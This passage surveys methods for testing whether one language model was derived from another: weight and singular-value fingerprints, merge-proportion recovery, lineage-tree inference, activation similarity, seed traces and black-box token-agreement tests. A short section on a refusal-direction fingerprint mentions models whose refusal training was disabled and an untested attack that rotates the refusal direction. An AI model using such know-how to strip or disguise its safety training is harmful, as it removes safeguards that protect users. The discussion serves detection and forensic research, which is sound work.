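*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostSpec, which uses the same two products but keeps only their singular values. Any matrix acts on a vector by rotating it, stretching it along perpendicular axes by amounts called singular values, and rotating it again (where a rotation may include a reflection). For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and swapping its rows does not change them. Reordering or rotating a copied model's internal coordinates changes the entries of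 the products but not their singular values.

Wang and colleagues expected the large singular values to survive fine-tuning, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small ones. They therefore cut off each list of singular values s₁, s₂, … at its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ = sⱼ / Σsᵢ.

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while 3 and 1 give about 1.75. The method then rescales each list to run from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between the lists for every pair of layers. If one model has more layers than the other, an algorithm looks for the in-order pairing of layers with the lowest total difference, including a penalty for each layer it skips. A formula then converts the average difference into a similarity between 0 and 1.

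The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 7B.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | How it was made | Weight cosine | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma 7B | long continued pretraining | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Llama 2 7B, permuted | disguise | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | pruning | 0.000 | 0.889 |
| Camelidae-8x7B | conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.020 | 0.976 |
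| Qwen2.5-7B | independent training | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OPT-6.7B | independent training | 0.000 | 0.503 |

GhostSpec detects the pruned and converted models, which the cosine misses completely, but it gives OPT, an unrelated model from Meta, a score of 0.50. On all 63 pairs that Wang and colleagues tested, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. (F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of related pairs that the test finds; 1 is perfect.) They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on those same pairs, so results on new pairs will probably be somewhat worse.

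They also tried to evade their own method by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an added reward for moving its singular values away from the original's. They found it difficult to change the values much without harming the model's performance, but they tested only one small model and one attack.

Wang and colleagues also examined the Pangu dispute. Of the models they compared with Pangu Pro MoE, the most similar were Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it, OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, while Yi-1.5-9B and Llama 2 13B had negligible similarity. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. The result usefully agrees with the earlier measurement, but both use the same attention tables and are open to the same objection about controls. Chen and colleagues found that the leading singular values of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B fall off in almost the same way despite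 the models' different sizes, so singular values may partly reflect how a developer builds its models.

Chen and colleagues make use of this resemblance. They want to sort pairs of models into three groups: those of independent origin, those from the same series, and those derived from the same base. For each table W they compute

t(W) = √(Σsᵢ²),

then correlate the resulting curves across layers. This quantity is also the square root of the sum of all squared weights in the table. If the mean weight is near zero, as one would expect, it equals the standard deviation times √N, so for any one table the new curve has practically the same shape as the old one. Any improvement must come mainly from other choices, such as including the three feed-forward tables as well as the four attention tables, and averaging the correlations over all seven.

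On more than 110 pairs, the method separated the three groups more clearly than AWM, HuRef or the standard-deviation curve. All four methods gave high scores to models with a common base, but the earlier ones had trouble telling same-series pairs from independent ones. HuRef could not compare models of different depth, and AWM did worse than guessing.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the test is for. If a developer trains a small and a large model separately, neither inherits weights from the other, so a test of descent should score them as unrelated, as AWM does. A score that rises for models from the same series helps identify who built a model, but an examiner who took it as evidence of copied weights could wrongly accuse someone who had copied only the training recipe.

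### Matching coordinates before comparing tables

Zeng and colleagues designed AWM by asking which changes a copyist can make to a model's weights without changing its behaviour. Every token enters the network as a row of the embedding table, a list of numbers that serve as its internal coordinates. By their analysis, the copyist can reorder these coordinates, flip their signs, or multiply them all by a constant c, provided the later layers change to match. The copyist can also rotate the outputs of the query and key tables. If A is the original and B the copy, then apart from the effects of further training,

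E_B = c E_A PD and W_B = c⁻¹ U W_A PD,

where E is the embedding table, W is a query or key table, P reorders the coordinates, D flips signs, and U is the rotation.

The method first recovers P and D from the embedding tables. It pairs the columns of the two tables as the order test pairs rows, using only the tokens shared by both vocabularies and ignoring the signs of the cosines. A negative cosine between paired columns means that the copyist flipped the column's sign.

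After restoring the order of the coordinates, AWM compares the query and key tables in a way that U cannot affect. Let X be a transposed query table, with one row for each internal coordinate. The table XXᵀ contains the inner products of all pairs of rows. Rotating X to XU leaves this table unchanged, because XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two such tables agree. Ordinary CKA tends to be too high for finite samples, so Zeng and colleagues use a corrected version, which ranges from −1 to 1. The final score is the average of its absolute value over the query and key tables of all layers. The whole computation takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

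Eight models derived from Llama 2 7B scored between 96.8% and 99.99% against it, and eight independent models scored below 1%. Zeng and colleagues then tested 60 derived models, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and 90 unrelated pairs. Every derived model scored higher than every unrelated pair.

Most results are reported as z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the mean for unrelated pairs. The z-scores ranged from 135 to 269 for the ten models with continued pretraining, and from 150 to 332 for the ten conversions to a mixture of experts. They are so large because unrelated pairs all score close to zero, with a standard deviation that works out to about 0.28 percentage points. Before conversion to z-scores, Qwen2.5-Coder scores about 38%. Mixtral, a mixture of experts that the test set lists as derived from Mistral 7B, scores about 67%.

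The weakest result is for Llama 3.2-1B, the heavily pruned model that the agreement test could match only in part. Its similarity is nearly 4%, a z-score of 12. That is weaker evidence than it would be if scores followed a normal distribution. The most similar unrelated pair scored 1.5%, already four standard deviations above the mean, so the distribution evidently has a longer tail. The 90 unrelated pairs also come from only 20 models. A similarity of 4% should count as only suggestive, while 38% is far above anything Zeng and colleagues saw among unrelated models.

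AWM works well on mixtures of experts because it uses only the embedding, query and key tables, which developers typically don't duplicate when they convert a dense model. This would make AWM suitable for the Pangu dispute, but Pangu was not among the 60 models. AWM might well miss a copy disguised the way Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2. They rotated the model's internal coordinates, which mixes them instead of only reordering them, so the columns of the original's and the copy's embedding tables would no longer correspond one to one.

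### Fingerprinting a model without downloading it

Investigations of copied models have often depended on individuals with the skill and spare time to do them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the June 2024 case of Llama3-V, which turned out to be substantially copied from another project, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They built modelDNA so that anyone could run and repeat such a check. It combines four kinds of measurement: standard-deviation curves, the small lists of biases and scaling factors in each layer, a sample of weights for computing cosines, and the 32 largest singular values of weight matrices in every fourth layer.

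Most models on Hugging Face come in a file format that begins with an index of each table's name, shape and position in the file, and the server lets programs download only parts of a file. modelDNA downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each table. For a model with 32 layers, seven tables per layer and two bytes per weight, that is about 235 MB, within the 100 to 300 MB that Bin Adil and Aamir give for a 7B model. The scan takes about two minutes.

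A fixed rule derives random-looking positions for the blocks from the table's role, layer and size, so any two models of the same shape yield weights from exactly the same positions. The cosine between the two samples is then an unbiased estimate of the cosine between the full tables.

A logistic formula combines the four measurements into a probability that the suspect derives from a given base. If a measurement is unavailable, modelDNA substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so missing data does not count as evidence for a match. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 suggestive. It can identify the right parent but misclassify how the suspect was derived from it. For example, it classified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned Llama 2, as a quantized copy because fine-tuning had changed it so little that its cosine similarity to Llama 2 was 0.9998.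 Rounding to 4 bits and light fine-tuning change the weights by similar amounts, so modelDNA cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Recovering the proportions of a merge

modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of a given shape, so it can also work out what went into a merge. Suppose a model has only two weights. Two developers fine-tune the base, (1, 1), into (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.1). Someone then merges these two models in undisclosed proportions and publishes the result, (1.14, 1.03).

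Subtracting the base from each parent gives the changes that fine-tuning made, (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). Subtracting the base from the merge gives (0.14, 0.03). The merge contains 0.14/0.2 = 0.7 of the first parent's change and 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 of the second's. These fractions add up to 1, so the merge is a weighted average of the two parents, with no separate share of the base: 0.7 × (1.2, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 1.1) = (1.14, 1.03).

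The subtraction gives a unique answer only because the proportions must sum to one. Taking −0.32 of the base, 0.8 of the first parent and 0.5 of the second also gives exactly (1.14, 1.03), but those proportions sum to 0.98. The common merging recipes meet this condition. In a plain average, the parents' proportions sum to one, and in the earlier formula with factors λ₁ and λ₂, the base's proportion is the remainder, 1 − λ₁ − λ₂.

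Real fingerprints have about half a million positions and only a few unknown shares. No set of shares fits every position perfectly, so modelDNA uses least squares. If y is the sample from the merge, x₀ the sample from the base and xᵢ the sample from candidate i, it chooses the shares βᵢ that minimise

‖(y − x₀) − Σβᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)‖².

With so many positions, the shares are usually unique even without the condition, but without it small errors would change them a lot, because the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base have nearly the same direction. The two parents in the example have a cosine of 0.99. Their changes from the base, (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1), are perpendicular, and changes from separate fine-tuning runs are usually close to perpendicular.

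Adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little, so a good fit does not prove that the model is a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir compute what fraction of the best single candidate's error disappears when they allow a mixture. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning scores around 0.4. A model that is only a sibling of one of the candidates can still score around 0.25. Their program reports a merge only if the score is at least 0.30, and the margin between a sibling and a fine-tuned merge is small.

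The method was tested on merged models with published merge recipes. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B, mixes two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The proportions follow one curve for the attention weights and an opposite curve for the feed-forward weights. The recovered proportions correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward. The main error was in the first layer, where the parents are almost identical and any mixture fits equally well.

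Monarch-7B combines three models with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit estimated these closely, at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but the program classified the result as ambiguous. Monarch was merged using DARE, a method that randomly discards part of each parent's changes, and the resulting noise kept the score at 0.219, which does not distinguish a merge from a sibling.

AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch, not a new merge. When Bin Adil and Aamir included Monarch among the candidates, their method assigned it a share of 1.000. When they included only more distant ancestors, it assigned one grandparent 0.44. The shares depend on the list of candidates, so they don't show how the model was made if its real parent is missing. The method also excludes merges that add or remove layers.

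*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* describes an earlier, simpler test on image models. The researchers averaged each pair of three unrelated base models in equal parts, then fine-tuned the results. Comparing each merge with the average of each base's fine-tuned versions identified both parents every time, although there were only three candidates. The cosines did not reveal the proportions. One merge had a cosine of 0.976 with one parent and 0.192 with the other, despite the equal shares.

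### Working out which model came first

Distances and cosines are the same both ways, so they do not show the direction of descent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, from 2024, looks for the direction in the weights themselves. It uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

k = E[(w − m)⁴] / (E[(w − m)²])²,

where E stands for the average over a table and m is the mean weight. The numbers −1, −1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 have a kurtosis of 4. In the experiments, kurtosis rose during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning. The suggested reason is that a model needs more varied weights to represent broad data than to perform a narrow task. Of two related fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is then probably the parent.

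To build a tree, the method gives each possible parent–child link a score, which is the distance between the two models plus a penalty if their kurtosis suggests that the child came first. It then chooses the tree with the lowest total score. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 2 apart. By distance alone, A → B → C, C → B → A, and a tree with B as the parent of both others all score 2. If the kurtosis falls from A to B to C and the penalty is 0.3, they score 2, 2.6 and 2.3, so the method chooses A → B → C. When there are too many models to list every possible tree, a standard algorithm finds the one with the lowest score.

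For models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, the method uses the rank of the difference between two models' weight matrices instead of the distance between them. If two models are made from the same base with rank-8 adapters, each differs from the base by a rank of at most 8, but they can differ from each other by a rank of up to 16. This makes it easy to identify the base as the parent.

The researchers tested this on groups of 105 image models, each group containing five family trees with the same architecture. The method sorted the models into the correct families without error. Within the families, it placed and oriented all links correctly when the adapters had different ranks, 96% when they all had the same rank, and 94% after full fine-tuning. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79%. The method also recovered three of the four links among five versions of Stable Diffusion,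 but it made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling.

The Stable Diffusion test depended on outside knowledge. Each version was a broader and better general model, so the researchers treated the later training as a continuation of pretraining and reversed the kurtosis rule. An examiner who did not know this would have mistaken the child for the parent. The same problem would arise with a model like Composer 2, which had both continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

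For real repositories, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses upload dates to decide which of two linked models is the parent. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented links on Hugging Face. The method also relies on several of uploaders' habits. Since 99.41% of quantized models have no children, it never makes one a parent. It treats models at zero distance as duplicates and keeps only one of them as a possible parent.

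Siblings are harder to place because a developer may train many versions of one base with slightly different settings, and these can be closer to each other than to their parent. In other cases a developer uploads successive snapshots of one training run, and each snapshot is the parent of the next. Horwitz and colleagues distinguish the two cases by checking whether models with similar weights also have similar upload dates. If so, they assume a chain and choose the nearest earlier model as the parent. Otherwise they choose the oldest of the nearest neighbours. The table shows the percentage of parents that each method identified correctly in three families.

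| Family on Hugging Face | All models assigned to the commonest parent | Model Tree Heritage Recovery | Model Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

The older method was at least 79% accurate on trees its developers had built. On the real Llama family, it did worse than assigning every model to the most common parent. Much of the difficulty seems to come from quantized copies, which are almost as close to every other model as the original is. When Horwitz and colleagues left out their rule about such copies, their own accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

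These results apply to careless uploaders, not dishonest ones. The 99.73% figure comes from links that people declared themselves. An upload date shows when someone published a model, not when they made it, so a thief could upload an unreleased model before its owner did. For merges, the method takes the parents from the model card if the card names them, so it does not solve the problem of undisclosed merges.

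In November 2026, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, published a way of inferring direction without weights or dates. It needs only the log-probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a child inherits some of this increase from its parent. For each task, such as translation or summarisation, let δ be the average log-probability per token under model m minus that under a possible parent f. If f really is the parent, δ should be large for the one task that m was trained on last and near zero for the others. The score is

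s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest differences and δ_min is the lowest.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a root model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Relative to the root, the intermediate model gains 1.0 on mathematics. The final model gains 0.9 on mathematics, having forgotten a little, and 0.8 on translation. Neither model changes on summarisation. From the intermediate to the final model, the differences are −0.1, 0.8 and 0, so the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. From the root to the final model, they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0, so the score is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. From the final model to the intermediate one, the score is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The method therefore places the intermediate model between the other two and gets the direction right. As before, an algorithm then finds the best overall tree, which here is the one with the highest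 total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified 74% of the parents when the test texts were the training examples, and 56% when they were other examples from the same sources. A baseline that made every model a child of the root would have identified 32%. Accuracy fell without the training examples mainly because inherited traces were harder to detect. With the training examples, models showed a gain on an ancestor's task in 92% of cases, but with the other examples they did so in only 46%, which is no better than chance. On trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy without the training examples was 23%, below the baseline.

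The examiner also has to know the root and every task used for fine-tuning, and no intermediate model may be missing. Ogawa and colleagues can estimate an unknown root, but without the training examples their method succeeded in only 15 of 25 trees. When the weights were available, the distances between them were enough to recover every link in these trees, but not its direction. The new method is therefore mainly useful for models whose weights are unavailable.

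Even a correct tree may not protect against someone who lies about which model is the parent. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a claimant who wants credit for another developer's model and presents one of its grandparents as the direct parent. The weights are related, so a test of shared origin would support the false claim.

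The check proposed by Shang and colleagues also uses θ₀, the parent's weights before its own training, which the platform keeps so that the claimant cannot alter them. From the weights of the alleged parent and child, θ_P and θ_C, the examiner builds a third model with weights θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C. This model is supposed to represent what changed during fine-tuning. The examiner sends test inputs to all three models and checks whether the responses of the child and the third model together account for those of the parent. Shang and colleagues present passing this check as a necessary condition for direct descent, so failing it rules out the claimant's model as the parent, but passing it does not by itself prove parentage.

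## Comparing the internal responses of two models

An examiner who has the weights of two models can also run both on the same texts and compare their activations. The examiner records the activations of one layer in each model, for example at the last token of each text. With 200 texts and a layer 4,096 units wide, this gives a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns. A pruned copy with layers 2,048 units wide gives 200 rows and 2,048 columns.

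Each row holds the activations for the same text in both tables, although the columns do not correspond. The examiner can therefore calculate, separately for each model, how similar the activations for each text are to those for every other text. This gives a 200 by 200 table of similarities for each model, regardless of the width of its layers.

### Centered kernel alignment

The usual way to compare two such tables is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which AWM applies to weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for activations. Let X and Y be the activation tables of the two models, after subtracting each column's mean from that column. The simplest version is

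CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of text-to-text similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. In words, CKA measures whether the texts that resemble each other inside one model also resemble each other inside the other. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer of model A has one unit, whose values on three texts are −1, 0 and 1 (X). A layer of model B has two units, one with the values −1, 0, 1 and the other with 1, −2, 1 (Y). Then ‖YᵀX‖² is 4, ‖XᵀX‖ is 2 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √40, so CKA is 4/(2√40), or about 0.32. If the values of B's second unit are a tenth as large (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), CKA rises above 0.999. The strongest patterns of activity dominate the score, so two models that share only those patterns can score close to 1.

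As in AWM, rotating or reordering a layer's coordinates does not affect CKA, but stretching some coordinates more than others does, as the example shows. This sensitivity is necessary because, as Kornblith and colleagues proved, a measure unaffected by every invertible change of coordinates cannot tell apart layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. Such a measure would fail here, with 4,096 units and only 200 texts.

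### REEF

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA to test whether one model descends from another, treating a high score as evidence that it does. The method runs 200 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, through both models and computes CKA on their layer 18 activations. In the paper's first experiment, models derived from Llama 2 7B averaged 0.997 at this layer, and unrelated models averaged 0.22.

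The scores of unrelated models fell as Zhang and colleagues added examples, and most leveled off after 200 to 300. The gap in scores between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting toxic language. A threshold chosen on one set of texts may therefore be wrong for another.

The table shows how REEF scored several kinds of derived model.

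| Suspect model | Compared with | What its makers did | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.996 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | pruned, then trained further | 0.968 |
| EvoLLM-JP 7B | its three parents | merged the parents' weights | 0.937 to 0.964 |
| Llama 2 7B, renumbered | Llama 2 7B | disguised | 1.000 |
| FuseLLM-7B | Llama 2 7B | combined the output distributions of three models | 0.9996 |
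| FuseLLM-7B | OpenLLaMA | as above | 0.671 |
| FuseLLM-7B | MPT-7B | as above | 0.620 |

Zhang and colleagues count all three FuseLLM results as successes. But FuseLLM's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2's and close to zero with those of the other two models, so it descends only from Llama 2 in the sense used here. They also report high scores for a similar model, FuseChat, but these match the scores of three pruned models in the same table to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the FuseChat scores should not count as evidence.

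Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade REEF by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-1.3B, with a penalty for resembling the original. The similarity did not fall when they combined the penalty with an ordinary task, and when they trained on the penalty alone, the model could only produce strings such as "and and and". The penalty applied to the models' output scores, while REEF compares internal layers, so a copyist who targeted layer 18 directly might do better.

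### Why independent models can have similar activations

Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the corpus of 1.5-Pints, a small open model, with a different data order and different settings. The new model's REEF score against the original was between 0.76 and 0.79, depending on the layer. A fine-tuned descendant scored at least 0.988 against its parent, so REEF ranked the pairs correctly. But 0.79 is far above the average of 0.22 for unrelated models, and just below the threshold of 0.8 that later studies use.

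Independent models can score higher still. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a CKA of 0.86 between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, and 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B. Solar-10.7B scored only 0.32 against Mistral 7B, even though it was built by expanding that model from 32 layers to 48.

Models trained from different random starting values rarely have similar weights, because those values determine which unit takes on which function. CKA ignores the functions of individual units and compares only how similar the texts are to one another within each model. Many of these similarities come from the texts themselves. Two French sentences about football share vocabulary, grammar and likely continuations, so any model that predicts text well is likely to process them similarly. Kornblith and colleagues observed the same effect in image networks, where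 networks with different starting weights had similar large principal components. These are the directions in which activations vary most, and they have the most influence on CKA.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and see more varied data. CKA results give this only limited support. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the highest CKA among all pairs of layers rises with the number of layers, even if the activations are random numbers. After correcting for this, the paper found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) instead uses a measure based on each input's nearest neighbours, because such measures do support the hypothesis.

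Some of the resemblance may therefore be an artefact. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) links the CKA expected by chance to a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary appreciably. An examiner can estimate this chance level by repeatedly shuffling the order of the texts in one model's table and recomputing CKA. Two models can also resemble each other because they learned similar things. Shuffling does not measure this kind of resemblance, so the examiner also needs independently trained controls. These should have a similar design, because *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the type of architecture predicted CKA in the middle layers better than the company or the training data did.

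Liu and colleagues instead use independent component analysis, a technique they borrow from brain imaging, to find 64 groups of units in each model that tend to be active together. They then track each group's average activity from token to token. The score is the highest rank correlation between any group in one model and any group in the other. Pairs from different developers scored between 0.17 and 0.38, well below Solar and Mistral at 0.574. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.575 against Qwen1.5-7B and 0.537 against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Like some weight fingerprints, the method therefore has difficulty distinguishing inherited weights from a shared developer and recipe.

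### Preferences that exist before training

*SeedPrints* looks for traces of the initialization in a model's responses. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained models already predict some tokens more often than others. Given random sequences of tokens, an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token for 10.2% of the sequences. With another seed, it predicted a different token most often, for 6.35% of the sequences. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, whose most common prediction never exceeded 0.09%, although an even spread would give each token only 0.002%.

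Li and colleagues trace the preference to the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. A function such as max(0, x) turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. The next table of random weights converts this average into a vector that is much the same for every input. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens, which removes some of the differences between them. The final activations therefore point in a similar direction, and the tokens whose own vectors lie in that direction get the highest scores.

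Training hides most of this preference without erasing it. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, compared a model during training with its untrained self and found correlations of only about 0.006. These remained above the level for unrelated models and did not decay to it. To detect such a faint signal, they combine many measurements:

1. The examiner feeds both models thousands of sequences of random vectors in place of word embeddings, so that neither model can respond with memorised text.
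2. For each model, the examiner averages every output over all the sequences and lists the outputs with the lowest averages. An output can be a token's score or a unit in the final layer. Training tends to disturb the least favoured outputs less than the others.
3. For each output on both lists, the examiner ranks the sequences by that output's relative strength in each model. Kendall's τ compares the two rankings. It is the share of pairs of sequences that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. With three sequences there are three pairs, and if two agree, τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
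4. A statistical test checks whether these values of τ are higher than values computed in the same way from random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of a shared origin.

Tong and colleagues trained four 12-layer Llama-style models on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. Comparing each trained model's final-layer activations with those from its own starting weights gave p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. Comparing them with activations from another seed's starting weights gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.43. REEF's scores for the matching pairs were only 0.33 to 0.38, so it did not detect the connection.

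The p-values are less reliable than those of the order test, because they rely on random numbers in place of unrelated models, and no symmetry argument guarantees that the two behave alike. In a repeat with Qwen-style models, two of the four mismatched pairs had p-values of 0.026 and 0.036, close to the threshold. SeedPrints should also be easier to evade than REEF, because if a copyist reordered the model's internal coordinates, the same random vectors would no longer have the same meaning in both models.

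The signal weakens with long training. Among descendants of Llama 2 7B, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for WizardMath, after 1.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, but only 0.002 for CodeLlama, after 500 billion. The order test still gave a strong signal for CodeLlama.

### Further training on stories and on code

Li and colleagues also report an experiment, first published with SeedPrints, on whether fingerprints reflect a model's ancestry or the subject of its latest training. They started with a small Llama-style model trained on web text and continued its training separately on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and The Stack, a collection of source code. As controls, they gave the same further training to a model started from a different seed. They compared all four resulting models with the original. The baseline methods count a score above 0.8 as a match.

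| Further training | Descends from the original? | SeedPrints p-value | REEF | Standard-deviation curve | Weight cosine | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | yes | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Stories | no | 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.950 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| Code | yes | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.557 | 0.489 | 0.585 | 0.123 |
| Code | no | 0.83 | 0.580 | 0.445 | 0.301 | 0.026 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the other methods largely track the similarity of the training material instead of lineage. The strongest evidence is that REEF scored the unrelated code model higher than the true descendant. The standard-deviation curve also wrongly matched the unrelated story model. But the weight cosine and HuRef ranked the true descendant first both times, and they failed on code only because the descendant's scores fell below 0.8. In the Qwen-style repeat, both clearly separated the two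 models on code. The weight cosine scored the descendant at 0.995 and the unrelated model at 0.328, and HuRef scored them at 0.976 and 0.038.

The result for REEF may not extend to large models either. CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, still scored 0.995 against Llama 2 after 500 billion tokens of further training. A small model trained on only 10 billion tokens may be easier to change.

Tong and colleagues also tested a fingerprint made from gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's error on an input would change if each weight changed slightly. The examiner runs the same inputs through both models, computes the gradients and compares summaries of them. Gradients depend on the current weights as well as the activations, so fine-tuning and quantization can easily disturb them. Tong and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradient method did worst in their benchmark.

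### The direction associated with refusal

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the internal effect of this training as a fingerprint. They give a model 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and record the activations at the last token. For each layer they compute

r = (μ_h − μ_s) / ‖μ_h − μ_s‖,

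where μ_h and μ_s are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They average r over the middle 90% of layers, rescale the result to length 1, and compare models by cosine similarity. About 500 prompts give almost the same fingerprint as the full set.

Xu and Sheng tested 76 derived models from six families, including quantized copies, models with adapters, fine-tunes and merges. In every case, the most similar base model was the correct one. Because the true family was always among the six candidates, this test does not measure how often the method would wrongly match an unrelated model to one of them. To avoid such false matches, they propose requiring a similarity of at least 0.2. Among eight independently trained models, no pair had a similarity above 0.031.

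Such low values are expected because unrelated models have unrelated internal coordinates. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. Much of the fingerprint's accuracy therefore seems to come from inherited coordinates rather than from anything distinctive about how a model refuses. Someone who copied a model could bring the similarity close to zero by reordering its coordinates, unless the examiner first realigned them, as AWM does.

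Fine-tuning can also change refusal itself. Two models whose makers had disabled refusal still had similarities of 0.47 and 0.50 with the base, well above 0.2. Both are variants of Llama 3, but the paper lists Llama 3.1 as the base model of that size, so the difference between versions may explain some of the drop in similarity. The remaining similarity may have little to do with refusal, since harmful and harmless prompts still differ in subject after a model has stopped refusing.

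Xu and Sheng suggest that a drop in similarity could reveal tampering with a model's safety training, but other changes lower similarity too. Merges scored between 0.67 and 0.79 against their base models, and a pruned Llama 3.1 scored 0.29 to 0.34 against other descendants of the same base. Xu and Sheng name one possible attack, fine-tuning designed to rotate the refusal direction while keeping the model useful, but did not test it.

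## Testing descent with questions alone

The tests described so far need the suspect model's weights, activations or at least log-probabilities. When a service returns only text, the examiner can still look for descent by asking the suspect and its possible parent the same questions, because derived models tend to answer somewhat like their parents. But text contains nothing like the neuron order that makes the weight tests so decisive, so the result depends heavily on which unrelated models the examiner chooses for comparison.

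### Counting matching tokens

The test developed by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compares a single token per question:

1. The examiner collects short, unfinished sentences with no obvious continuation. Nikolić and colleagues had five language models write them, including "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
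2. The examiner sends the same prompts to the suspect, the candidate base and several control models, and records the first token of each reply. This should be the model's most probable token. If a service adds randomness, the examiner can repeat the prompt and take the commonest reply.
3. For the base and for each control, the examiner computes the agreement rate, the share of prompts on which that model and the suspect gave the same token.
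4. For each control, a z-test checks whether the suspect agrees more with the base than with the control. The null hypothesis is that it does not, and that any lead comes from the luck of the prompts.
5. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for the number of tests. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The examiner reports descent only if every p-value passes.

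Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, a suspect agrees with the base 62% of the time and with three controls 55%, 48% and 40% of the time. The standard z-test for two rates a and b is

z = (a − b) / √(2m̄(1 − m̄)/T),

where m̄ is the mean of the two rates and T is the number of prompts. For the closest control, m̄ is 0.585 and the denominator is 0.022, so z is about 3.2 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.0007. The p-values for the other two controls are below 10⁻⁹. The thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. If the rates were the same but came from only 100 prompts, z for the closest control would be about 1.0 and the p-value 0.16, which shows nothing.

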